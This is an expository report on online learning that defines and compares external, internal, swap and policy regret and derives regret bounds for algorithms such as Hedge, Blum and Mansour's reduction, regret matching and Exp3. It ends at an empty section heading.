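# External, internal, swap and policy regret: four standards of hindsight optimality

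## What regret measures and how the four standards differ

In online learning, regret is the difference between the loss a decision maker suffered and the loss it would have suffered under some alternative behaviour. The field lies between machine learning and game theory, and it studies repeated decisions without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. A commuter, for instance, picks a route every morning without knowing where the traffic will be. No method can guarantee her a short drive, because on some days every road is slow, but a method can guarantee that after enough mornings, no simple alternative, such as always taking the ring road, would have saved her much time per day.

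The value of that promise depends on which alternatives count as simple and how one calculates what they would have lost. External regret, internal regret, swap regret and policy regret differ on these two points, and a learner can do perfectly by one standard and badly by another. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, motivate the subject with a seller of learning algorithms who dreads a visit from a client who has reviewed the record and found that a simple policy of his own would have lost far less. Each standard corresponds to a different complaint that such a client might make.

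### The repeated decision problem

The learner has $N$ actions and plays for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it chooses a probability distribution $p_t$ over the actions, where $p_t(i)$ is the probability of action $i$. An adversary assigns every action a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner's expected loss for the round is $\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$. "Adversary" is the customary word for whatever produces the losses, which may be the weather, other drivers, or an opponent trying to harm the learner. The proofs assume such an opponent because the guarantees have to hold in the worst case.

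The learner randomizes because an adversary can exploit deterministic choices. If the learner put all its probability on one action each round, the adversary could give that action loss 1 and every other action loss 0, and the learner would lose $T$ in total. At least one action was chosen in no more than $T/N$ of the rounds, so playing it throughout would have lost no more than $T/N$. Blum and Mansour use this argument in their textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* to show that a deterministic learner with ten actions can lose ten times as much as the best single action.

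After each round the learner gets one of two kinds of feedback. Under full information it sees the losses of all $N$ actions. Under bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits") it draws one action from $p_t$ and sees only that action's loss. The commuter has bandit feedback if she knows only how long her own route took. The kind of feedback changes what a learner can achieve but not the definition of regret, which can depend on losses the learner never saw.

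The last ingredient is what the adversary may react to. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) have the adversary choose a function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for every round $t$ before play begins. Each function takes the learner's actions up to and including round $t$ and returns a loss. This does not weaken the adversary, since any reaction it could have come up with during play is a function of what had happened by then. Fixing the functions in advance also determines what would have happened had the learner played differently.

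For an oblivious adversary, $f_t$ depends only on the current action $x_t$, so $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\ell_t(x_t)$. For an adaptive adversary, $f_t$ can depend on all the actions so far. Adversaries with memory $m$ are between the two, because their $f_t$ depends only on $x_{t-m},\dots,x_t$, the current action and the $m$ before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0. Memory 1 is enough to express a switching cost, which is an extra charge in every round in which the learner changes its action, such as the commission a fund pays on each trade. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) treat switching costs as a separate, milder case and prove that a learner can control them more easily than bounded memory in general.

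Papers define "adaptive" slightly differently. In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) call an adversary "adaptive" if it can react to the learner's past distributions, and "strong adaptive" if it also sees the current distribution $p_t$ before it fixes the losses. Under Blum and Mansour's order of moves, the adversary is strong adaptive.

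### Which changes count, and whether the environment reacts to them

A definition of regret has to specify the comparators, the alternative behaviours against which the learner's loss is measured. A useful definition has to restrict them, because no learner can guarantee low regret against the best sequence of actions if that sequence may change action every round. Suppose the adversary always gives loss 0 to the action with the least probability under $p_t$ and loss 1 to all the others. The least probability is at most $1/N$, so the learner loses at least $1-1/N$ per round, while the sequence of zero-loss actions loses nothing. The regret is then at least $T(1-1/N)$, as Blum and Mansour prove in their chapter, and with four actions that is three quarters of the largest possible loss.

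The most common restriction admits only the $N$ constant comparators, each of which plays one action in every round. This gives external regret:

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)\;-\;\min_{j}\sum_{t}\ell_t(j).$$

External regret can be negative, because a learner that changes its action at the right moments may beat every constant choice.

The comparators for internal and swap regret start instead from the learner's own play and edit it. For internal regret the edit replaces one action $i$ by one action $j$ in every round where the learner played $i$, and leaves the rest alone. The client's complaint is now that on all the days when the algorithm bought IBM it should have bought Microsoft. Since the learner plays $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, the saving in round $t$ is $p_t(i)$ times the difference between the two losses, and

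$$R_{\text{int}}=\max_{i,j}\sum_{t}p_t(i)\,\bigl(\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(j)\bigr).$$

Swap regret admits any replacement rule $F$ that sends each action to some action, possibly itself, and applies all the replacements at once:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{F}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}p_t(i)\,\bigl(\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(F(i))\bigr).$$

Internal and swap regret cannot be negative, because the rule that replaces nothing saves exactly 0. With four actions there are 4 constant comparators, 12 single replacements and $4^4=256$ replacement rules. The replacement that a rule $F$ makes in a round depends only on the action the learner chose, but that action may be quite informative. If the learner tends to buy IBM on one kind of day and Ford on another, its choice is a clue to the kind of day, and $F$ can use that clue while a constant comparator cannot.

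External, internal and swap regret belong to a larger family called Φ-regret, where Φ is the set of allowed transformations of the learner's play. Constant transformations give external regret, and the set of all transformations gives swap regret. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) explains the range between these two and develops several intermediate sets. A larger Φ gives a more demanding standard. Blum and Mansour go further by including rules that depend on the history of play and by weighting the rounds, so that regret can be measured over only some of them, such as those that fall on Mondays.

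The other choice concerns the environment. All three formulas use the losses $\ell_t(i)$ that the actions carried in the rounds as they occurred. If the adversary is adaptive, those losses are partly its reactions to what the learner really did. Formally, $\ell_t(i)$ is then $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},i)$, where $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$ are the actions that the learner drew. The formulas change the current action and hold the past fixed, in every round separately, so the reactions stay frozen even though the comparator would have created a different past. Arora and colleagues object that this is a baseline nobody could have played. Their remedy, policy regret, runs the rulebook again from the start with the comparator in the learner's place:

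$$R_{\text{pol}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Bigr]\;-\;\min_{y}\sum_{t}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The expectation is over the learner's random draws. In this basic form, policy regret uses the same $N$ constant comparators as external regret, so the two notions differ only in how they treat the environment's reactions. The reactions can also be replayed for an edited sequence, which fills the remaining places in the scheme. Arora and colleagues define such a policy Φ-regret, in which the comparator's loss is $\sum_t f_t(\phi(X_1),\dots,\phi(X_t))$ for a transformation $\phi$ in Φ.

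| Changes that count | Reactions frozen | Reactions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed action throughout | External regret | Policy regret |
| One action replaced by another | Internal regret | Internal policy regret |
| Any replacement rule | Swap regret | Swap policy regret |

Under each standard, the learner aims for "no regret" of the corresponding kind, which means that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the regret per round tends to zero. If regret is proportional to $T$, the regret per round stays constant however long the learner plays.

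### How external, internal and swap regret are related

External and internal regret are each at most swap regret, because swap regret is a maximum over all replacement rules. These include the rules that send every action to the same action $j$, which define external regret, and the rules that replace a single action with another, which define internal regret.

In the other direction, swap regret is at most $N$ times internal regret. What $F$ does to action 1 has no effect on what it saves on action 2, so the best rule can be put together one action at a time, and

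$$R_{\text{swap}}=\sum_{i}\,\max_{j}\sum_{t}p_t(i)\,\bigl(\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(j)\bigr).$$

None of the $N$ terms in this sum is negative, and the largest is the internal regret, which gives the bound. The factor $N$ is reached when the learner plays action 1 for the first $T/N$ rounds, action 2 for the next $T/N$, and so on, and the action in play always loses 1 while all the others lose 0. Replacing a single action then saves at most $T/N$, while replacing every action with a different one saves $T$.

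Together the two bounds give $R_{\text{ext}}\le R_{\text{swap}}\le N\,R_{\text{int}}$. For a fixed number of actions, then, a learner with no internal regret also has no swap regret and no external regret. The converse fails because a learner can have external regret of exactly zero and swap regret proportional to $T$. Blum and Mansour's chapter includes an exercise to show that the ratio of swap regret to external regret has no upper limit, even with three actions.

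Several papers use "internal regret" to mean what this report calls swap regret. Even Blum and Mansour, who introduced the name "swap regret", use "internal regret" in the title and abstract of the same paper. Peng and Rubinstein trace the history in an appendix. The usual citation for internal regret is a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra on calibrated forecasting. That paper does not use the term, and the quantity it defines is nearly swap regret, since it adds up the best saving for every action. It uses the actions drawn rather than their probabilities, a difference that matters against an adaptive adversary. A paper by Foster and Vohra a year later has a stricter version, which sums over all the profitable replacements of each action. Most authors today define internal regret as only the single largest saving.

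For a fixed $N$ the confusion matters little, since all these quantities per round go to zero together. It matters when $N$ is large and the goal is only a small fixed regret per round. Peng and Rubinstein point out that a learner that always plays all its actions with equal probability has internal regret of at most $T/N$, because each $p_t(i)$ is $1/N$. If there are a thousand actions, one of which always loses 0 while the others always lose 1, this learner loses 0.999 per round and never improves. Its internal regret is only 0.001 per round, while its external and swap regret are both 0.999.

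### Four actions over six rounds

A small example shows how the notions differ. The learner has actions A, B, C and D. It plays A in rounds 1 to 3 and B in rounds 4 to 6, and the losses are as follows.

| Rounds | Learner plays | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Loss of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total over six rounds | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |

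The learner loses 0.5 in every round, for a total of 3. The best constant actions, C and D, would also have lost 3, so the external regret is 0.

Replacing A with C lowers the learner's loss by 0.5 in each of three rounds, or 1.5 in total, and replacing B with D lowers it by the same amount. Every other replacement of A or B raises the total loss by 1.5, and replacing C or D changes nothing because the learner never played them. The internal regret is therefore 1.5. A swap rule can make both helpful replacements at once, which reduces the total loss from 3 to 0, so the swap regret is 3. Under either of Foster and Vohra's older definitions, the "internal" regret would also be 3. The inequalities hold strictly, since 0 is less than 3 and 3 is less than four times 1.5.

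The table shows that the learner switches actions when conditions change after round 3, but in each half it picks an action that is worse than another available one. Comparing the learner with constant actions doesn't reveal this mistake, because no single action does well in both halves. C and D each lose nothing in one half and 1 per round in the other, and A and B each lose more than that in total. If the same six rounds repeat over and over, external regret is 0 at the end of every cycle, while internal regret grows as $T/4$ and swap regret as $T/2$. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2026 tutorial on Φ-regret, has a similar example with three actions. The learner exactly matches the best fixed strategy, but exchanging actions 1 and 2 would have given it the best possible result in every round.

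Under bandit feedback, incidentally, this learner would have seen the number 0.5 six times and nothing else.

Policy regret depends on how the losses were generated, which the table doesn't show. Suppose first that the adversary is oblivious. Then $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ is $\ell_t(y)$, so replaying the game with C throughout gives the same column of losses, and the policy regret is 0, equal to the external regret. The two regrets are equal for any oblivious losses, because their formulas match term by term. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) concludes from this that any lower bound on external regret against oblivious adversaries is also a lower bound on policy regret.

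If the adversary is instead adaptive, the table records what each action would have lost after the history that actually occurred. In round 2, the entry 0 for C is the loss of playing C after A. A learner that always plays C would be playing C after C, and the table doesn't show that loss. For B, C and D, the table therefore gives the loss of always playing that action only in the first round, which has no history. For A, it gives the losses in the first four rounds, because the learner had played only A before each of them.

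The table is consistent with every policy regret from −1.5 to 3, so it doesn't settle whether the learner did better or worse than the best constant action. One possible rulebook agrees with the table as long as the learner's past is the actual one, and sets every loss to 0 after any departure from it. Always playing C would then have given a total loss of 0, so the policy regret is 3. Another rulebook agrees with the table in the same way but sets every loss to 1 after a departure. The best constant action is then A, which loses 0.5 three times and 1 three times, for a total of 4.5. The policy regret is −1.5, which means the learner did better than any constant action would have. Knowing that the adversary has memory 1 would settle two more entries, those for always playing B in rounds 5 and 6, but wouldn't narrow the range.

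## Algorithms for external, internal and swap regret

A learner can use one simple method, exponential weights, to achieve no external, internal or swap regret. Applying it to the actions controls external regret. To control internal or swap regret, the learner applies it to replacement rules and solves a system of linear equations in every round. These algorithms use the losses as they occurred, so their guarantees don't by themselves extend to policy regret.

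### Exponential weights

Exponential weights, which many authors call Hedge, needs full information. The learner keeps a weight for every action, and the weight shrinks exponentially with the action's total loss so far. If $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the total loss of action $i$ before round $t$, then

$$w_t(i)=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)},\qquad W_t=\sum_i w_t(i),\qquad p_t(i)=\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}.$$

The learning rate $\eta>0$ controls how strongly the learner reacts to losses. With a tiny $\eta$ the learner keeps playing all actions about equally, while a huge $\eta$ makes it put nearly all its probability on the action with the lowest total loss so far, which is predictable enough for an adversary to exploit.

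The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight $W_t$. In round $t$ it changes by the factor $W_{t+1}/W_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, holds for any random quantity $X$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta X}\le -\eta\,\mathbb{E}X+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

(The second derivative of the left side in $\eta$ is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4.) Let $\hat L$ be the learner's total expected loss. Applying the lemma in each round and adding up gives $\ln(W_{T+1}/W_1)\le-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8$. In the other direction, $W_1=N$, and $W_{T+1}$ is at least the final weight of any single action $j$, so $\ln(W_{T+1}/W_1)\ge-\eta L_T(j)-\ln N$. Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$,

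$$\hat L-L_T(j)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. This holds for every $j$, so it bounds the external regret.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. With 1,000 actions it is about 186, less than twice as large. If $T$ isn't known in advance, the learner can restart with a new $\eta$ after blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, which multiplies the bound by less than 3.5.

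No algorithm can do much better. If all losses are fair coin flips, every learner's expected loss is $T/2$, and each action's total loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt T/2$. When $N$ and $T$ are large, the lowest of the $N$ totals is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below $T/2$. That distance is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, the same as the bound for Hedge.

The bound applies to expected losses. If the learner samples its actions at random, and the adversary fixes each round's losses without seeing that round's sample, the learner's actual total loss exceeds its total expected loss by more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$.

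The inequalities in the proof hold for every sequence of loss vectors, even if the adversary sees $p_t$ before choosing $\ell_t$. The guarantee therefore formally covers adaptive and even strong adaptive adversaries, but only for external regret, which evaluates the best fixed action on the losses that occurred and ignores how the adversary would have reacted to that action.

### Why Hedge alone doesn't control swap regret

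*Introduction*, the tutorial chapter on Φ-regret, notes that multiplicative weights, the family that includes Hedge, can have swap regret proportional to $T$. This happens, for example, with the following losses for three actions.

| Rounds | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | What Hedge plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Almost always A |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Almost always A |
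| 6,001 to 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B about equally |
| Total | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | |

Hedge's external regret is at most 74 here. But it plays B almost only in the last block, where B loses 1 and C loses 0. Replacing B with C would reduce its loss by about 1,950. If the blocks grow in proportion to $T$, this reduction grows as $T/5$.

Hedge weights actions only by their total performance. C did so badly in the first 6,000 rounds that it gets almost no weight until the very end. That bad start is irrelevant to what should have replaced B, because the learner hardly played B in those rounds. To determine what should replace an action, the learner needs a separate record for each action it plays.

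### Blum and Mansour's reduction

Blum and Mansour keep such records by running $N$ copies of an external-regret algorithm, one for each action. Copy $i$ searches for the best replacement for action $i$. Each round has three steps.

1. Every copy $i$ outputs a distribution $q_i$ over the $N$ actions. These distributions are the rows of a matrix $Q$.
2. The learner computes a distribution $p$ that satisfies $p=pQ$, that is, $p(j)=\sum_i p(i)\,q_i(j)$ for every $j$, and plays it.
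3. When the losses $\ell$ arrive, the learner passes the scaled loss vector $p(i)\,\ell$ to copy $i$, and every copy updates.

A distribution with $p=pQ$ is a stationary distribution of $Q$. If a random walker starts from an action drawn from $p$ and jumps from action $i$ to action $j$ with probability $q_i(j)$, its position after the jump still has distribution $p$. Every such transition matrix $Q$ has a stationary distribution. The learner can therefore draw its action directly from $p$, or equivalently draw a copy $i$ from $p$ and then an action from $q_i$.

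Suppose there are two actions, copy 1 proposes (0.7, 0.3) and copy 2 proposes (0.4, 0.6). Stationarity requires $p(1)=0.7\,p(1)+0.4\,p(2)$, so $0.3\,p(1)=0.4\,p(2)$ and the learner plays (4/7, 3/7). If action 1 has loss 1 and action 2 has loss 0, the learner's expected loss is 4/7. Copy 1 receives the losses (4/7, 0) and, having put 0.7 on action 1, loses $0.7\times4/7=0.4$. Copy 2 receives (3/7, 0) and loses $0.4\times3/7\approx0.171$. The two losses add up to the learner's loss of 4/7. If both copies run Hedge with $\eta=0.5$, their next proposals are about (0.637, 0.363) and (0.350, 0.650), and the learner's probability of action 1 falls from 0.571 to 0.491.

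If the learner played a different distribution, the copies' total loss would not equal the learner's. For example, if it played (0.5, 0.5) and scaled the losses accordingly, the copies would lose 0.55 in total while the learner lost 0.5. With the opposite losses, the copies would lose 0.45 and the learner 0.5. In the second case, the copies' total would leave out 0.05 of the learner's loss, so a guarantee about the copies would no longer apply to the learner.

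The proof uses just this equality. In each round the copies together lose $\sum_i p(i)\,(q_i\cdot\ell)=pQ\ell=p\cdot\ell$. Let $R_i$ be the external regret of copy $i$ on its scaled losses. For any action $j$,

$$\sum_t p_t(i)\,(q_{t,i}\cdot\ell_t)\;\le\;\sum_t p_t(i)\,\ell_t(j)+R_i.$$

Since $j$ can be any action, we can set $j = F(i)$ for any replacement rule $F$. When we add the inequalities for all $N$ copies, the left side becomes the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right becomes the loss after applying $F$. So the swap regret is at most $\sum_i R_i$.

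What remains is to bound this sum. Using $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ for every copy gives $N\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, which is too pessimistic, because the copies share the losses of $T$ rounds between them. If the copies run Hedge, the losses of copy $i$ in round $t$ lie between 0 and $p_t(i)$. The term $\eta^2/8$ in Hoeffding's lemma then shrinks to $\eta^2p_t(i)^2/8$, so that

$$R_i\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{8}\sum_t p_t(i)^2.$$

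In every round the squares $p_t(i)^2$ sum to at most 1. With the same $\eta$ for all copies, therefore,

$$R_{\text{swap}}\;\le\;\frac{N\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\,N\ln N}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8N\ln N}{T}}.$$

Blum and Mansour get the same order, $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, without requiring Hedge. They assume an algorithm whose external regret is of order $\sqrt{L_{\min}\log N}+\log N$, where $L_{\min}$ is the total loss of the best action. Since the learner scales the losses, the values of $L_{\min}$ for the $N$ copies add up to at most $T$, so the sum of their square roots is at most $\sqrt{NT}$.

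The bound on swap regret is thus $\sqrt N$ times the bound on external regret. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about 339 for swap regret and 107 for external regret. The bound for Hedge guarantees a regret per round of at most $\varepsilon$ after $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, and the bound for the $N$ copies guarantees it after $N$ times as many. For 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are about 35,000 and 35 million rounds.

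### One learner for internal regret

For internal regret, a single external-regret learner is enough. The reduction goes back to Stoltz and Lugosi (2005), in *Internal Regret in On-Line Portfolio Selection*. It treats each of the $N(N-1)$ replacements "$i$ becomes $j$" as one option and runs Hedge over these options. Suppose Hedge gives the replacement of $i$ by $j$ the probability $\Delta(i,j)$. The learner then plays a distribution $p$ that a random replacement drawn from $\Delta$ would leave unchanged on average:

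$$\sum_{i\ne j}p(i)\,\Delta(i,j)=p(j)\sum_{k\ne j}\Delta(j,k)\qquad\text{for every }j.$$

The left side is the probability mass that the replacement moves into action $j$, and the right side is the mass that it moves out. After the round, the learner assigns each replacement the loss that $p$ would have had with that replacement applied. The average of these losses under $\Delta$ equals the learner's own loss, because the average replacement leaves $p$ unchanged. The external regret of Hedge over the replacements is therefore the learner's internal regret, and it is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(N(N-1))}$, which is less than $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

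With two actions, if Hedge puts weight 3/7 on replacing action 1 with action 2 and 4/7 on the reverse, the balance condition is $\tfrac37\,p(1)=\tfrac47\,p(2)$, so the learner again plays (4/7, 3/7).

In *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021) contrast the two constructions by the number of external-regret learners they need, one for internal regret and $N$ for swap regret. The better choice depends on which regret is to be bounded. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the single learner's internal regret is at most 150, while the $N$ copies guarantee 339. But the single learner's bound directly implies only a swap-regret bound $N$ times larger, or 1,500. Blum and Mansour calculate that, in general, the single learner's swap-regret bound is worse than theirs by a factor of order $\sqrt N$. They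 also acknowledge that the single-learner approach works for any convex loss function, whereas theirs requires linear losses.

### Regret matching

An older procedure does without exponential weights and without a learning rate that depends on the horizon. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, call it regret matching. They state it for payoffs. In terms of losses, the learner keeps for each pair of actions $j$ and $k$ the average saving from replacing $j$ with $k$,

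$$D_t(j,k)=\frac1t\sum_{s\le t:\,X_s=j}\bigl(\ell_s(j)-\ell_s(k)\bigr),\qquad R_t(j,k)=\max\{D_t(j,k),0\},$$

where $X_s$ is the action it drew in round $s$. If it has just played $j$, then in the next round it switches to each other action $k$ with probability $R_t(j,k)/\mu$ and otherwise plays $j$ again. The constant $\mu$ has to be large enough for the probability of staying to be positive. For losses between 0 and 1, anything above $N-1$ will do.

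Suppose the learner has four actions and has played A for three rounds, with losses of 0.5 for A, 0 for C and 1 for B and D. Replacing A with C would have saved 0.5 per round, and no other replacement would have helped. With $\mu=4$, the learner moves to C with probability 0.125 and stays with A with probability 0.875. Hedge would instead give every action some probability, including those that look worse.

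Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player of a game uses this rule, the joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Against an arbitrary opponent, however, the rule's tendency to repeat the last action can keep internal regret from vanishing. Suppose there are two actions, $\mu=2$, and the opponent always gives loss 1 to the action the learner played in the previous round and 0 to the other. The learner then incurs loss 1 when it stays and 0 when it switches. If it switches in a fraction $s$ of rounds, the average reduction in loss from each of the two replacements settles at $D=(1-2s)/2$ in the long run. The learner switches with probability $D/2$, so $s=D/2$ and $D=1/3$, which means the internal regret stays at 1/3 per round however long the game lasts.

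A second version of the procedure avoids this. The switching probabilities define a random walk on the actions, and instead of taking one step of that walk per round, the learner plays its stationary distribution $q$, for which

$$\sum_k q(k)\,R_t(k,j)=q(j)\sum_k R_t(j,k)\qquad\text{for every }j.$$

This is the balance condition of Stoltz and Lugosi, with positive regrets in place of the probabilities from Hedge. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that all internal regrets per round then converge to zero with probability one, whatever the other players do. Their proof uses David Blackwell's theorem about steering an average of vectors towards a target set. Here the vector lists the regrets for all pairs, and the target is the region where no regret is positive. The balance condition makes the expected change in the regret vector perpendicular to its positive part. Each round changes only the $N-1$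 entries for the action just played, each by at most 1, so the expected squared length of the positive part of the total regrets grows by at most $N-1$. After $T$ rounds, the expected internal regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{T(N-1)}$.

For large $N$, this bound is much worse than $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds it is 300, twice the bound of 150 for Hedge over the same replacements. But the learner doesn't need to know $T$ or tune any parameters.

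### One scheme for all of them

Greenwald and Jafari (2003), in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, treated external and internal regret as cases of Φ-regret, where Φ can be any chosen set of transformations. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, gave a general algorithm for minimizing Φ-regret. It combines an external-regret algorithm that chooses among the transformations in Φ with a method for finding fixed points. In round $t$, the external-regret algorithm selects a transformation $\phi_t$, which may be a mixture of simple ones. The learner plays a fixed point of $\phi_t$, a distribution $x_t$ with $\phi_t(x_t)=x_t$. It then gives the external-regret algorithm the loss that $\phi(x_t)$ would have incurred for each $\phi$ in Φ.

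The proof is short. The external regret over transformations is

$$\sum_t \ell_t\cdot\phi_t(x_t)-\min_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_t\ell_t\cdot\phi(x_t),$$

and because $\phi_t(x_t)=x_t$, the first sum is the learner's own loss. The whole expression is then its Φ-regret by definition. In effect, the learner looks for the edit that its record most recommends and plays a distribution on which that edit has no effect.

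The algorithms described so far differ only in the set of rules and in how the learner weights them. The bounds in this table are for full information.

| Algorithm | Rules in Φ | Weighting of the rules | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $N$ constant rules | Exponential | External: $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ |
| Single learner over replacements | $N(N-1)$ single replacements | Exponential | Internal: $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(N(N-1))}$ |
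| Regret matching, stationary version | $N(N-1)$ single replacements | Proportional to positive regret | Internal: $\sqrt{T(N-1)}$ |
| $N$ copies of Hedge | $N^N$ replacement rules | Exponential | Swap: $\sqrt{(T/2)\,N\ln N}$ |

For constant rules, the learner does not need to solve for the fixed point. A mixture of constant rules maps every distribution over actions to the same distribution, which is therefore the fixed point, and the learner plays it.

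The last row is less obvious, since Blum and Mansour never list the $N^N$ rules. Suppose the learner did run Hedge over all of them. The loss of a rule $F$ in round $t$ is $\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(F(i))$. An exponential turns sums into products, so the weight of $F$ is a product of $N$ factors, and factor $i$ depends only on $F(i)$. Choosing a rule in proportion to these weights is therefore the same as choosing $F(1),\dots,F(N)$ independently, each from its own small Hedge with $N$ weights. These small Hedges are the $N$ copies, with the same learning rate. The general bound for Hedge with $N^N$ options is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(N^N)}$, which is the bound already derived. The learner needs only $N^2$ weights instead of $N^N$, which for ten actions means 100 instead of ten billion.

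This works because the replacement for each action can be chosen independently of the others. For an arbitrary list of $K$ rules, Blum and Mansour give another algorithm, which also allows $M$ different ways of weighting the rounds. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{TN\log(MK)}$ for every combination of rule and weighting. For all $N^N$ rules with a single weighting, that bound is $N\sqrt{T\log N}$, so the more general method's bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt N$ in this case.

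Computing fixed points is the most computationally demanding step, and no algorithm can avoid it entirely. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) credits Hazan and Kale with proving this in 2007. The proof relies on the fact that any no-Φ-regret algorithm can be used to compute fixed points. Given a rule $\phi$, one sets the loss vector in every round to $x_t-\phi(x_t)$, suitably rescaled. The regret against $\phi$ is then proportional to the sum of the squared distances between $x_t$ and $\phi(x_t)$. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, some of the $x_t$ must come very close to being fixed points.

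Approximate fixed points are good enough, however. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, which adds only order $\sqrt T$ to the regret. Zhang and colleagues obtain the approximation without solving linear equations. For a matrix $Q$ of replacement probabilities, the learner starts from any distribution $x_1$, computes $x_2=x_1Q$, $x_3=x_2Q$ and so on, and plays the average $p$ of the first $L$ of them. Almost everything cancels in the difference

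$$p-pQ=\frac{x_1-x_{L+1}}{L},$$

so the learner's loss differs from that of the copies by at most $1/L$ per round. Averaging matters because the sequence itself need not settle down. If $Q$ always exchanges two actions, $x_1,x_2,\dots$ can alternate forever, while their average approaches (1/2, 1/2).

*Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) describes an alternative in which the learner forecasts the coming losses and plays the best response to its forecast. If the forecasts satisfy a sufficiently strong form of calibration, the learner has no Φ-regret.

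### The cost of bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the losses it doesn't see. The basic method, which *Bandit theory part I* (2016) presents as Exp3, runs Hedge on these estimates. After drawing action $i$, the learner records $\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)$ for it and 0 for every other action. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.1 and its loss is 0.5, the estimate is 5 when the action is drawn and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5.

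The estimates are right on average but vary a lot, which raises the regret. In the proof for Hedge, a term that depends on the squared estimates replaces $\eta^2/8$. Its expectation is at most $\eta^2N/2$, so the expected regret against any fixed action is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta NT/2$. With the best $\eta$, this bound equals $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, which is $2\sqrt N$ times the bound under full information. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 107 to 679. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck later removed the logarithm with a different algorithm, achieving the best possible rate, of order $\sqrt{TN}$.

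A further difficulty with swap regret is that copy $i$ may receive feedback about an action to which it gave probability zero, because the learner draws its action from $p$ rather than from copy $i$'s proposal $q_i$. Blum and Mansour deal with this by switching from losses to gains and dividing the observed gain among the copies. When the learner draws action $k$, copy $i$ gets the share $p(i)\,q_i(k)/p(k)$, and by stationarity the shares add up to 1. Their algorithm's swap regret is of order $N\sqrt{TN\log N}$.

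*A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito, 2020) gives a simpler reduction with a better bound. The learner still computes the stationary distribution $p$, but then draws a copy $i$ from $p$, draws an action from $q_i$, and updates only copy $i$, using the unscaled feedback. That copy therefore receives the same kind of feedback as if it were playing by itself. If copy $i$ is active in $T_i$ rounds and has external regret $r(T_i)$, the total is $\sum_i r(T_i)$. For a concave function $r$, this sum is largest when all the $T_i$ are equal, so the expected swap regret is at most $N\,r(T/N)$. The copies need a regret guarantee that doesn't require knowing $T_i$ in advance.

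If $r(T)$ is of order $\sqrt{TN}$, the bound under bandit feedback is $N\sqrt T$. The full-information rate $\sqrt{T\log N}$ gives $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, as before, but with one update per round instead of $N$. The algorithm must still compute the stationary distribution, which takes roughly $N^2$ time.

### How much swap regret is unavoidable

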